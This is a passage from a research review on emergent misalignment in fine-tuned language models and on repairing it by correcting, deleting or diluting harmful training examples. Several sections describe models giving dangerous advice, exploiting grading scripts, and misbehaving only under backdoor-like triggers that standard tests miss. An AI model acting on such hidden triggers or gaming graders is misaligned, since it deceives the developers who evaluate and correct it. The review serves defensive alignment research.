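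However, the model's medical answers hardly improved. Their score rose by 3.3 points, which isn't a meaningful change by Epifano's criteria, while correction raised it by 17.3 points. A developer who can't find the harmful examples might reduce broad misalignment this way, but the model would still give bad medical advice, and a developer who tested only the EM rate wouldn't notice.

### Choosing which examples to correct

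The judge model's ratings, which helped in choosing a quarter of the medical advice to correct, also did best with a smaller budget. Epifano corrected 685 examples chosen in several ways:

| Method for choosing what to correct | Bad advice among the 685 | EM rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judge model | 684 | 22.3% |
| Attribution | 526 | 25.1% |
| Random choice from the bad advice | 685 | 24.8% |
| Random choice from the whole dataset | 339 | 25.7% |

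Attribution ranks examples by their influence, estimated here from gradients. The judge's choices gave an EM rate 2.8 points lower than the choices made by attribution, partly because 159 of the latter were harmless.

Attribution failed to predict the effect of deleting new random groups, but so did the judge's ratings and the true labels, which had correlations of only 0.06 and 0.04 with the measured effects. Because even the true labels, which identify the bad advice perfectly, fail this test, it can't show which method is best at finding that advice.

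Several features of the test made it hard to pass. It measured changes in the probability of 71 misaligned answers, 67 of them to a single question about gender roles. The measurements also changed considerably when Epifano retrained some of the models with another seed. Six of the ten groups used in development came from an earlier gradient ranking, which may have inflated attribution's score of 0.87 there.

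Attribution has worked better elsewhere. Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models for each choice of data, which gives a much more reliable comparison. Deleting the most influential 20% of their bad career advice significantly changed the misalignment rate, while deleting the 20% that a safety classifier rated most harmful did not. The influential examples tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but those qualities explained only part of the ranking. Rankings computed for one model also worked less well on another, so a developer may have to recompute them for each new model.

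A probe can be cheaper than a judge. Xiao and Aranguri ranked their preference pairs with a probe for about $30, compared with $500 for a judge model and $320 for a gradient method. The probe's ranking also led to the lowest rate of harmful responses, perhaps partly because the behaviour was hard to spot in the text. *Concept Influence* reports that a simple probe was about 20 times faster than standard influence functions, with comparable results in many of its tests.

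Most of these studies tested their rankings by deleting examples. The most harmful examples may not be the ones where a correction helps most, and no method yet directly predicts how much a correction will help.

### How many correct answers are needed

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 answers about code, finance, health or law. They varied the share of correct answers from 10% to 90%. Because the total stayed the same, each increase amounted to replacing wrong answers with right ones, although they didn't compare this with deletion. With obviously wrong answers as the bad data, they found:

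| Share of correct answers | Misaligned answers, finance | Misaligned answers, law | Dangerous advice per 100 questions, finance | Dangerous advice per 100 questions, law |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 22.5% | 29.7% | 72 | 87 |
| 25% | 9.5% | 2.3% | 51 | 37 |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 10 | 6 |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The models gave misaligned answers to general questions and dangerous advice on the subject of their training data. The misaligned answers disappeared first. When half the training examples were correct, a developer who tested only for broad misalignment would have found none, but the finance model still gave dangerous advice on one question in ten.

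Ouyang and colleagues conclude that at least half of the answers must be correct for a model to recover reliably. This is a rough guide at best. The paper is inconsistent about whether 10% to 25% wrong answers do much damage. Its misalignment figures for health are also identical to those for finance, which looks like a copying error. The team generated answers at temperature 0, which makes a model give its most likely answer each time and can hide occasional misbehaviour.

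Other experiments found misalignment well above the 50% mark. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also varied the mixture in sets of 6,000 examples for GPT-4o. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but for code it took 75%. The "toxic persona" feature became more active with only 5% bad data, when the model's answers still showed no misalignment. In Epifano's experiment, a quarter of the dataset was still bad advice after half of the bad advice had been corrected, and the EM rate was still 14.1%.

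The type of good data may explain some of the difference. In Ouyang and colleagues' datasets, all the good answers were on the same subject as the bad ones, while Epifano's good data was mostly general chat. But the two studies also used different models and tests, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### Corrections or just more good data?

Epifano raises, and partly accepts, the objection that the experiments show the value of adding good data, not of correcting particular examples. Correct answers to other medical questions gave some of the benefit, and so did answers about bicycles and pets. The random selection from the whole dataset also supports the objection, because rewriting 339 bad answers and 346 ordinary ones lowered the EM rate almost as much as correcting 685 bad ones.

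Epifano replies that the practical advice still holds. Deleting the harmful examples adds no good answers, and it lowered the EM rate by at most 4 points in any experiment. Correcting the harmful examples seems to lower the rate by a few points more than good answers elsewhere do, and it also improves the model's answers on their subject.

This is a good reason to correct harmful examples rather than only delete them. It is a weaker reason to prefer correction to deleting them and writing the same number of good answers to other questions. Only six pairs of models, in two sets of three, test that second comparison. Correction did better in both sets, but clearly so in only one. An estimate from the published p-values, treating the six pairs as a single sample, puts the advantage at roughly 2 to 8 points. Epifano didn't plan a combined test, so this estimate deserves less weight than the planned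 tests, but it suggests that an advantage of zero is unlikely. It can't show whether the advantage comes from matching the prompts or from the weaker questions used for comparison.

The objection is also too broad. Half of the original dataset was already ordinary, harmless conversation, and the EM rate was still 28.5%. Replacing deleted advice with 1,712 human answers made no clear difference. The additions that worked were all practical advice written by a language model. That pattern comes from a handful of conditions with few seeds, and nobody has tested it directly.

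For a developer who has already found the harmful examples, correcting them takes only slightly less work than the alternative. Each correction requires a new answer, while the alternative requires a new question as well.

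## Can corrective examples repair a model that has already learned the harm?

A developer who discovers the harmful examples only after training can often repair the model with a short round of corrective replay. In experiments, this has removed most of the measured misalignment, sometimes within a few dozen steps, but it hasn't fully restored the quality of the model's answers. There is little evidence that a repair survives later training.

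### The same corrections, used afterwards

Epifano started from the three Qwen models that had trained on the unedited mixture of bad medical advice and ordinary chat. Each model then trained for another 107 steps, an eighth of the original training, on one of three sets of 1,712 examples. One set held the corrections for a quarter of the bad advice, another held correct answers to newly generated medical questions, and the last held ordinary conversations. The table also gives the judge's scores for answers to the held-back medical questions:

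| Model | EM rate | Answer quality (0 to 100) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original Qwen | 0.6% | 85.5 |
| After the unedited mixture | 28.5% | about 22 |
| Then ordinary chat | 14.9% | about 60 |
| Then correct answers to new medical questions | 2.5% | 72.7 |
| Then corrections of the bad advice | 2.4% | 75.0 |

Corrections lowered the EM rate by 12.5 points more than ordinary chat did (95% interval 5.8 to 19.2). Ordinary chat alone recovered much of the lost quality and produced about half of the total reduction in the EM rate, so the corrections would have seemed about twice as effective without that comparison.

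Matching the harmful prompts made almost no difference to the EM rate. The gap between the two medical sets was 0.1 points, with a narrow interval of −1.5 to 1.3. Under one of the three judge models, though, corrections had a small advantage of 0.6 points. A developer who no longer has the harmful examples but knows their subject could therefore repair the model with correct answers to other questions on that subject.

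Timing seems to matter much more. When Epifano put the same 1,712 corrections into the dataset before training, the EM rate was 19.5%. Training on them afterwards, as replay, brought the rate down to 2.4%, even though these models had already trained on all of the bad advice. This is probably because no bad advice competes with the corrections during replay. The experiment wasn't designed to compare the two approaches, and replay adds 107 training steps, but it's hard to attribute a 17-point gap to those steps alone.

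The training loss may help explain why the medical answers worked better than chat. The average loss on the corrections fell from 1.49 to 1.18, while the loss on ordinary chat started at 0.63 and barely changed. Epifano infers that the model already predicted ordinary chat well and learned most from the answers it got wrong. The original mixture also contained thousands of conversations from the same source as the chat, so an unfamiliar kind of chat might have worked better.

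After corrective replay, 71 to 80 of each model's 1,120 test answers looked like refusals, compared with 139 to 151 after ordinary chat. So although a model can lower its EM rate by declining to answer, refusals don't explain the success of the corrections.

### Realignment in 35 steps

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had earlier shown that a repair can work quickly. They took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 insecure coding answers, and trained it further on either secure code or correct health advice. After 35 steps of four examples each, the model trained on secure code gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time, and the one trained on health advice did so 0.5% of the time. The 0.1% came from one ambiguous answer.

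They call this "emergent re-alignment" because a small amount of narrow training again changes the model's behaviour broadly, this time for the better. They explain it mainly by the "toxic persona" feature, which they think the model acquires during pretraining. When they weakened this feature without retraining the model, misalignment also fell. If a few internal features control much of the misbehaviour, a small amount of training may be enough to weaken them again.

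The model repaired with health advice was more likely to show the original fault, writing insecure code, than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that correct data on the original subject reverses the harmful training, while correct data on another subject mainly stops the misbehaviour from spreading. On a broader set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour became less common, but some remained above their original level after 180 steps.

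*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that most of the models tested recovered partially or fully. The exception was the smallest model trained on insecure code, whose average harmfulness score was 0.21 before the attempted repair and 0.23 after it.

### Repair with unrelated data

The repair data doesn't have to contain advice. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in art, which made it broadly misaligned. They then tried four repairs with 2,000 examples each: correct financial advice, correct medical advice, general-knowledge questions, and a self-recognition task in which the model sees two summaries of a news article and answers "1" or "2" to identify the one it wrote.

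The team averaged four measures of misalignment, including false answers on a standard test and willingness to frame a colleague. Each of the four repairs lowered the average from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.03 for the original model. Results varied more on two open models. On Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, correct advice worked best and self-recognition worked least well. On ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, correct advice again worked best overall, but self-recognition did better than general knowledge.

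Tagade and colleagues suggest that a repair works by restoring an ability that the harmful training damaged. To test this, they trained misaligned Qwen models to count the words in a text. Training on unpopular tastes had clearly damaged Qwen's counting, and training on risky financial advice had damaged it slightly. The counting training reduced misalignment in both cases. Training on bad medical advice had improved Qwen's counting, and in that case the counting training had no effect on misalignment.

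This pattern fits their explanation, but it comes from three kinds of harmful data on a single model. The large improvement after only slight damage to counting fits less well. The team guesses that the exercise happened to restore other abilities too.

Another of their experiments gives stronger evidence that the content of the repair data matters. They kept the self-recognition task but assigned the answers "1" and "2" at random. This worsened the existing misalignment in both open models. Extra training in an unrelated format therefore isn't enough, and it can do harm if the answers are wrong.

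### A single refusal

The smallest repair so far uses one example. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) repaired models that had stopped refusing harmful requests after training on harmful questions and answers. They trained each model ten times on the same exchange, in which a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant politely declines. Llama-2-Chat had written the refusals for 256 candidate exchanges, and an algorithm picked this one.

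The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse. The team measured it on 330 requests before the attack, after training on 100 or 1,000 harmful examples, and after the repair:

| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | Repaired | After 1,000 harmful examples | Repaired |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% | 99.4% | 0.0% |
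| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% | 100.0% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% | 100.0% | 10.6% |

The attack success rate on GPT-4.1 fell from 96.4% after 100 harmful examples to 0% after the repair. The repair used ten examples, the minimum that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts. The method also worked when the attack had tied harmful answers to a trigger phrase. Llama's attack success rate with the trigger present fell from 92.7% to 0%.

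The choice of refusal made some difference. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a general refusal about security checks lowered the rate from 95.2% to 0%, while a refusal to write malware lowered it only to 16.4%. Using more than one example added little safety and made the models worse at the task they had been fine-tuned for.

Repair with a single corrective example reduced task performance very little. Llama models trained on a mixture of mathematics problems and 100 harmful examples scored 84.7% in mathematics both before and after the repair. All three models in the table refused more harmful requests after the repair than they had originally, so it would be worth testing whether they had also started to refuse harmless questions that merely sound dangerous. Tests of mathematics, database queries and dialogue summaries wouldn't show this.

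These results are about refusals, not emergent misalignment. Nearly the same refusal is acceptable for thousands of requests, but a model can't learn how to treat a burn from a refusal.

### Why so little data might be enough

Zhang, He and colleagues looked for an answer in the gradient of the refusal example. For each layer this gradient is a matrix, and a standard method called singular value decomposition splits it into separate directions with strengths $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$, from strongest to weakest. The share of the gradient's energy in the strongest $k$ directions is

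$$\text{CER}(k) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

The strongest 20 directions held 86% to 95% of the energy in four open models. They overlapped heavily with the directions for the average of all 256 refusals (0.85 to 0.94, where 1 is complete overlap). One refusal therefore changes the weights in much the same way as all 256 do. The team also reports that the main directions run nearly opposite to those of harmful examples, so each step undoes some of the attack.

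They add a proof about the speed of the repair. Let $\mathcal{L}^*$ be the lowest possible loss on the safety data and $\eta$ the step size. Under the proof's assumptions, each step shrinks the remaining loss by at least a fixed proportion:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{t+1}) - \mathcal{L}^* \le (1-\mu\eta)\,\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_t) - \mathcal{L}^*\big), \qquad \eta \le \frac{1}{\ell r}$$

Here $\ell$ limits how sharply the loss curves, $r$ is roughly the number of directions in which it curves much, and $\mu$ measures how steep it remains away from the minimum. If $\mu\eta$ is 0.1, 22 steps remove at least 90% of the remaining loss. The number of parameters doesn't appear, so a larger model doesn't necessarily take longer to repair. In the experiments, Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within ten passes.

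The proof covers only how fast the model learns the refusals it trains on. It doesn't show that the model will then refuse other requests. The argument for that relies on the overlap between gradients.

Repair could also be easy because the harmful training removed very little. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), ten safety examples restored refusals lost through training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Adding a fixed prefix, without retraining, lowered the attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version of Llama-3.1-8B and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. A prefix can't teach the model what is dangerous, so the model must still have had some of that knowledge.

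*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) similarly argues that training on insecure code causes emergent misalignment by eroding the model's alignment instead of teaching it something new. It compared the probabilities that three Qwen models assigned to a harmful answer. The misaligned model's probabilities resembled those of the base model, which had never trained as a chat assistant, while the ordinary chat model gave the harmful answer a much lower probability.

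Erosion of safety training can't be the whole explanation, though. Wang and colleagues also used the bad advice to train a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. This version showed no general misalignment before that training, and afterwards it was about as misaligned as the safety-trained version. The persona explanation fits this result better. Erosion may still explain lost refusals well, and the prefix result directly supports that explanation.

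### How much of the repair is due to answer length?

Some fast repairs may depend on a difference between the datasets that is unrelated to harm. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. The results looked good at first. About 40 safe examples realigned the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice.

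The team then noticed that the safe answers, which GPT-4o had written, were much longer than the risky ones. They repeated the experiment with safe and risky answers of similar length. This time, the second round of risky advice made the repaired model misaligned again. They saw similar trends with bad medical advice.

Rao and colleagues conclude that rapid realignment largely disappears once length is controlled. Their reported results support a narrower claim, that the repaired model's resistance to new harm disappears. They still report a trend of realignment with the length-matched data, but give no figures for its speed. The evaluation was also small, with eight questions, 50 answers to each and one judge model.

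They don't explain why length matters. One possibility is that longer answers contribute more tokens to the loss, so 40 of them amount to more training than 40 short ones. The model may also learn to write longer, more cautious answers that a judge tends to score as safer.

Length probably doesn't explain why corrections did better than chat in Epifano's replay experiment. Epifano chose ordinary conversations whose answers were about as long as the corrections. The answers totalled about 116,000 tokens for the corrections, 113,000 for the other medical answers and 130,000 for ordinary chat. The chat prompts were much longer, but prompts don't count towards the loss.

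The other repairs have weaker controls or none. Wang and colleagues don't describe matching the lengths of their repair data to the insecure code. Tagade and colleagues don't describe matching the lengths of their training answers either, although they used a version of their truthfulness test that removes a length bias. In their random-label experiment, the random and correct answers were all single digits. Training on the correct answers reduced misalignment while training on the random ones increased it, so short answers alone can't explain the reduction.

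In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues use a single short refusal and report no comparison with an equally short harmless answer. Refusals on different subjects had different effects, which suggests that content matters somewhat, but doesn't show how much a brief, polite reply about something else would have achieved.

### Does the repair last?

Rao and colleagues' matched-length experiment shows that further harmful training can undo a repair. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) put Llama-3.1-8B through five rounds of harmful training, each followed by a repair, using a method that combines ordinary fine-tuning with preference pairs. The repairs continued to work well, but each tended to leave the model slightly less safe than the last. Later rounds of harmful training also had less effect, and the model's general ability declined modestly.

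Their other experiments show that unnecessary repairs can do damage. Most of their attempts to make Google's Gemma 2 unsafe failed. When they "repaired" it anyway, several of the methods made it less safe.

Quick recovery may be a sign that the change is easy to reverse. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that misaligned models recovered quickly when trained on benign data, and that models given extra safety training lost its effects just as readily when trained on unsafe data. The length of the first training stage made no difference. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) describes a similar tendency for models to drift back towards their pretrained behaviour, and finds that more deeply aligned models returned faster.

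Training a model on good advice in advance doesn't reliably protect it either. Tagade and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on correct financial or medical advice before exposing it to risky financial advice. This data had worked best as a repair, but using it beforehand made the resulting misalignment worse. Self-recognition training was more consistent and never made misalignment substantially worse in their tests.

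Developers are more likely to train a repaired model on ordinary data than on deliberately harmful data, but there appears to be no published test of whether a repair lasts through further training on ordinary data. Epifano leaves the question to future work.

Refusals restored by corrective examples may not survive later training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, training on 100 harmless instructions raised one Llama model's attack success rate to 85.7%, and nothing suggests that a model repaired with a few refusals would be more resistant. Mixing safety data into later rounds, including refusals the model wrote itself, might help. Emergent misalignment could behave differently, since training on ordinary chat lowered its rate in Epifano's experiment, though it can also persist in responses to particular prompts that the standard questions don't include. Until someone tests whether repairs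 last through further training, a developer would have to retest a repaired model after every later round.

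## Is the harmful behaviour removed, or only confined to certain prompts?

Mixing harmful examples with benign ones often produces a model that behaves well on standard test questions but badly on prompts that resemble the harmful examples. Replacing the harmful examples should leave less of this conditional misalignment than diluting them, because a corrective example keeps the original prompt and teaches the model a good answer to it. Several experiments from 2026 suggest this, but none measures conditional misalignment both after deleting a set of examples and after correcting the same set. Epifano didn't test for conditional misalignment, and acknowledges that it could affect the results for deletion, correction and replay.

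### Poisonous fish recipes

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. Every recipe for fish or seafood contained something poisonous, such as a tablespoon of crushed oleander leaves on baked cod, and the rest were safe. In one version of the data, 20% of the recipes were poisonous.

The team then asked the eight standard EM questions in two forms, one ordinary and one that mentioned fish or the sea. For three of the questions, GPT-4o's rates of misaligned answers were:

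| Subject of the question | Ordinary version | Fish or sea version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Being bored on a trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| Making money quickly | 0% | 4.3% |
| Inviting historical figures to dinner | 0% | 1.4% |

The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness. A developer who ran only the usual tests would have found nothing wrong.

GPT-4.1 was less neatly divided. It gave some misaligned answers to the ordinary questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

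### Insecure code among ordinary conversations

The recipes were all similar in form, but the same thing happened when the harmful and benign examples looked completely different. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure coding answers with ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the standard questions with and without a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string.

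Without the coding prompt, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, whether insecure code made up 90% or 20% of the training examples. With the prompt, the rate was 25.0% at 90% insecure code and 22.3% at 20%, so diluting the insecure code made little difference. GPT-4.1's rate with the prompt fell somewhat more, from 43.3% to 31.2%.

By contrast, adding one ordinary conversation for every nine coding examples was enough to hide nearly all of the misalignment that insecure code alone causes on the standard questions.

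The pattern also appeared outside OpenAI's models, in DeepSeek-V3.1, including when the harmful examples were bad security advice rather than code. In that case, asking the model to explain things to a complete beginner brought the misalignment back.

Betley and colleagues' control experiment, in which users wanted the insecure code for teaching, is also less reassuring than it first appeared. When Dubiński and colleagues presented the questions as material for a class, GPT-4.1 models trained on the control data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while GPT-4o models did so only 0.3% of the time.

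### Benign training afterwards

Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on insecure code and then on ordinary helpful conversations. After 10,000 of these conversations, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original model.

The most comparable figure for a model without the later training is 25.0%, from the mixture with 90% insecure code, which suggests that the later training removed about 98% of the triggered misalignment. The benign data also seems to have worked much better when used after the harmful examples than when mixed with them. The corrective replay results show a similar advantage for training afterwards.

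The remaining misaligned answers still matter, because they came mainly from two of the eight questions and because coding assistants routinely receive prompts that mention code. More data didn't fully solve the problem either, since some triggered misalignment persisted in DeepSeek-V3.1 after about 43,000 benign examples.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that harmful training shifts a model's general behaviour and also teaches it to behave differently when certain features, such as a code template, are present. Benign conversations reverse the general shift, but they contain few of those features, so they do less to change how the model behaves when they are present.

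### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Clean data can leave a trigger in place or, worse, lead to new harmful-looking behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where such behaviour appeared only after they added clean examples to the training set.

In their simplest experiment, they told Qwen3-8B to reply only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, so any effect would be subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that doesn't visibly show it. A second copy of Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. With these added, the trained model answered in German for 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and for none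 that didn't.

Longer training doesn't explain this. Training on the original 5,000 lists for the same number of steps produced no German at all.

The team found a smaller effect with misalignment. They used inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to each harmful example, so that the model associates the behaviour with the instruction and behaves well without it. The harmful examples were answers that exploited how a task was graded, paired with the instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading script. The clean examples were the model's own answers to similar tasks, with an ordinary assistant prompt.

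Under the grading instruction, 4.3% of the untrained model's answers to general questions were misaligned. Training on 970 harmful examples raised this rate only slightly, to 6.7%. When only 194 of the 970 examples were harmful and the rest were clean, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under the ordinary assistant prompt, the model trained on this mixture had a rate of 4.5%, about the same as the untrained model.

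The clean data had the strongest effect when it resembled the harmful data. The misalignment rate was 9.7% with general instructions as the clean data and 6.0% with mathematics problems. In the German experiment, replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions eliminated the effect, as did removing the users' names from every example.

Strengthening of this kind isn't inevitable. Clarke and colleagues did not find it with risky financial advice, which made the model misaligned without any clean data. There, the clean data confined the misalignment to the trigger:

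| Harmful examples | Trigger in the harmful examples | Clean examples | Misaligned with trigger | Misaligned without trigger |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,500 | None | 0 | – | 19.0–25.0% |
| 1,500 | None | 30,000 | – | 3.4–6.4% |
| 1,500 | Instruction to be evil | 30,000 | 49.4–54.2% | 3.3–5.4% |
| 6,000 | Meaningless tag | 30,000 | 38.7–43.5% | at most 3.6% |

The original model's rate was 4.8%. Dilution therefore worked well, at least on the prompts tested, when the harmful examples had no added trigger. When they had one, the model was misaligned about half the time on prompts containing the trigger, though it looked just as safe on other prompts. The result with the meaningless tag is more convincing, since a model might respond badly to an instruction to be evil even without harmful training.

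All of the language experiments used small models, and most used adapters instead of full fine-tuning.

### A regression model of the effect

Clarke and colleagues explain the German result with ridge regression, a standard statistical method that fits data while keeping the coefficients small. In their model, a harmful example has two features, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name Michael). The two always appear together, so it's impossible to tell from the harmful data which one is associated with the trait.

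Let $b_{\text{task}}$ and $b_{\text{trig}}$ be the amounts of the trait that the trained model links to the task and to the trigger. There are $h$ harmful examples, each showing one unit of the trait, and $n$ clean examples, which show none of it and have no trigger. The number $q$ measures how similar the clean task is to the harmful one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). Leaving out random noise, training minimises

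$$h(1-b_{\text{task}}-b_{\text{trig}})^2 + q\,n\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + a\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + c\,b_{\text{trig}}^2$$

The first term is the error on the harmful examples and the second is the error on the clean ones. The last two penalise moving away from the original model. Clarke and colleagues assume that $a$ is much smaller than $c$. The task is a prominent feature of the whole example and the trigger is only a name, so linking the trait to the task takes a smaller change to the model.

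At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to both amounts are zero. If $r = 1-b_{\text{task}}-b_{\text{trig}}$ is the part of the trait that the model hasn't yet accounted for, this gives

$$(a+qn)\,b_{\text{task}} = h\,r \qquad\text{and}\qquad c\,b_{\text{trig}} = h\,r$$

Solving each equation for its $b$ and substituting both into the definition of $r$ gives the amount linked to the trigger:

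$$b_{\text{trig}} = \frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{h}+\dfrac{c}{a+qn}}$$

Suppose $a = 1$, $c = 10$ and there are 20 harmful examples. Without clean data, $b_{\text{trig}} = 1/(1+0.5+10)$, or about 0.09, and $b_{\text{task}}$ is 0.87. The model has linked the trait almost entirely to continuing lists. An ordinary conversation with Michael has no list to continue, so the model shows very little of the trait there.

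Adding 100 clean examples of the same task ($q = 1$) reduces the last term in the denominator from 10 to about 0.1, so $b_{\text{trig}}$ rises to 0.63 and $b_{\text{task}}$ drops to 0.06. The clean lists are examples of the task without the trait, so the name explains the trait better than the task does. Adding 100 unrelated examples ($q = 0$) instead would have left $b_{\text{trig}}$ at 0.09.

The formula reproduces the general shape of the results, but Clarke and colleagues present it only as a simplified hypothesis. It predicts that training on harmful examples alone should never make the trait appear in ordinary conversation, however many there are, yet the trait did appear in Google's Gemma 3 4B with 50,000 or more examples. The formula also leaves out the choice of optimizer, which had a large effect in their experiments.

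### What this implies for replacement

Clarke and colleagues did not apply their model to corrective examples, so what follows is an inference from it. A corrective example contains the trigger but shows none of the trait. If a developer corrects $k$ of the triggered examples and leaves $h$ harmful ones, the error on the corrected examples adds $k(b_{\text{task}}+b_{\text{trig}})^2$ to the quantity that training minimises. The solution becomes

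$$b_{\text{trig}} = \frac{h}{h+k}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{h+k}+\dfrac{c}{a+qn}}$$

Replacement doesn't change the total $h+k$, so the second fraction stays the same. The link to the trigger is therefore proportional to the share of harmful answers left, and correcting half of them halves the link.

Starting from the example above, with 20 harmful examples and 100 clean ones, the options compare as follows:

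| Change to the training data | Amount of the trait linked to the trigger |
|---|---:|
| None | 0.63 |
| Add 100 more clean examples without the trigger | 0.65 |
| Delete 10 harmful examples | 0.48 |
| Correct 10 harmful examples and keep the trigger | 0.31 |

Diluting the harmful examples with more clean data slightly strengthens the link, because it becomes even clearer that the task isn't responsible. Deletion helps less than correction, and its benefit nearly disappears when there are many harmful examples. With 200 harmful examples instead of 20, deleting half would lower the amount only from 0.87 to 0.83, while correcting half would still halve it.

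Optimus's success against backdoors fits this prediction, though its better detector may also have contributed.

By the same reasoning, replacement could backfire if a detector finds every harmful example without the trigger and misses every one with it. The corrections would then be clean examples of the same task without the trigger, which is the kind of data that strengthens the link between the trigger and the harmful behaviour. With 20 missed examples and 100 corrections, $b_{\text{trig}}$ would be 0.63. If the developer instead deleted the 100 detected examples and the dataset had no other data like them, it would be 0.09. After deletion, the model would still misbehave on the original task, but it would do so with or without the trigger, which is easier to notice. A developer should therefore check whether the examples a detector misses have something in common, such as a source, a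 format or a user name.

### Experiments that come close to a direct test

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of replacement itself in *Don't Inoculate Everything*. They trained models on examples that combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as technical vocabulary with harmful financial advice. Most examples came with an instruction asking for the unwanted trait, and this instruction acted as a trigger. They then replaced up to half of the answers under this instruction with clean answers to the same requests.

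Averaged over six combinations of model and trait, the unwanted trait under the trigger fell roughly in line with the share of bad answers left, as the extended formula predicts. Much of it remained even when half of the answers were clean. It hardly appeared under other prompts at any level of replacement. However, the experiment did not test deleting the bad answers instead of replacing them, and some of the unwanted traits were harmless, such as writing in capital letters.

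*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to repair models after training. The team used three models that had learned from dangerous extreme-sports advice under an inoculation prompt. The models behaved well without the prompt, but with it they gave misaligned answers 28.9% to 40.4% of the time. The team collected up to 200 answers from each model without the prompt, then trained that model to give the same answers with it.

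One pass through this data reduced triggered misalignment to nearly zero. Training on 200 general instructions without the trigger reduced it only partly. After the repair, reworded and indirect versions of the trigger produced at most 3% misaligned answers. After similar training on medical and financial advice, misaligned answers remained mainly when a prompt told the model to be malicious and evil. The main test was small, with eight questions and five answers to each.

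This result may qualify Epifano's finding, based on standard questions, that a repair doesn't need the harmful prompts. If those prompts share a trigger, corrections that include the trigger could work better, but only test questions containing it would show the difference.

Mai and Kaczér (2026), in *ContextLift*, tested the importance of the prompt in another way. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad security, legal or medical advice and added ordinary questions with good answers, equal to 20% of the harmful data. In some versions, half of these additions were copies of the other half, with the same answers but a sentence about the user's situation added to the question. One copy mentioned many security alerts on a laptop and then asked for the Instagram account of a film character.

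They then asked the standard questions with a sentence that hinted at the subject of the harmful data. A user might mention changing passwords at work and then ask how to make money quickly. The rates of misaligned answers were:

| Good examples added | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| Ordinary questions | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half repeated without an extra sentence | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
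| Half repeated with a sentence from everyday chats | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Half repeated with a sentence from the harmful data | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

On prompts without the hint, good answers to ordinary questions had already lowered misalignment from 34–38% to 1.9–5.6%. Most of the remaining misalignment therefore appeared only with certain prompts, and good answers reduced it much more when they came with the same kind of context as the harmful ones.

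The everyday sentences produced about three quarters of the extra benefit without mentioning the harmful subject, which complicates this explanation. The models may have learned, in part, to misbehave when a user describes a situation before asking for something. Sentences from the harmful data still helped further on all three subjects.

A developer can use this method without finding any harmful examples. It removes much of the broad misalignment but doesn't correct the harmful advice. When users asked directly about the subject of the training data, between 92.9% and 98.6% of the answers were still misaligned. Replacement is better suited to fixing both problems, provided that the detector finds enough of the bad answers.

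### How to tell removal from confinement

An evaluation has to include prompts that resemble the harmful data in subject, format and system prompt. A developer who has found harmful examples is well placed to write these prompts, and should keep a copy of the examples after deleting or correcting them. Each prompt needs a matched version without the resemblance. Mai and Kaczér also used unrelated sentences of a similar form, such as ones about reorganising recipe cards, which shows whether the subject matters or any introduction would have the same effect.

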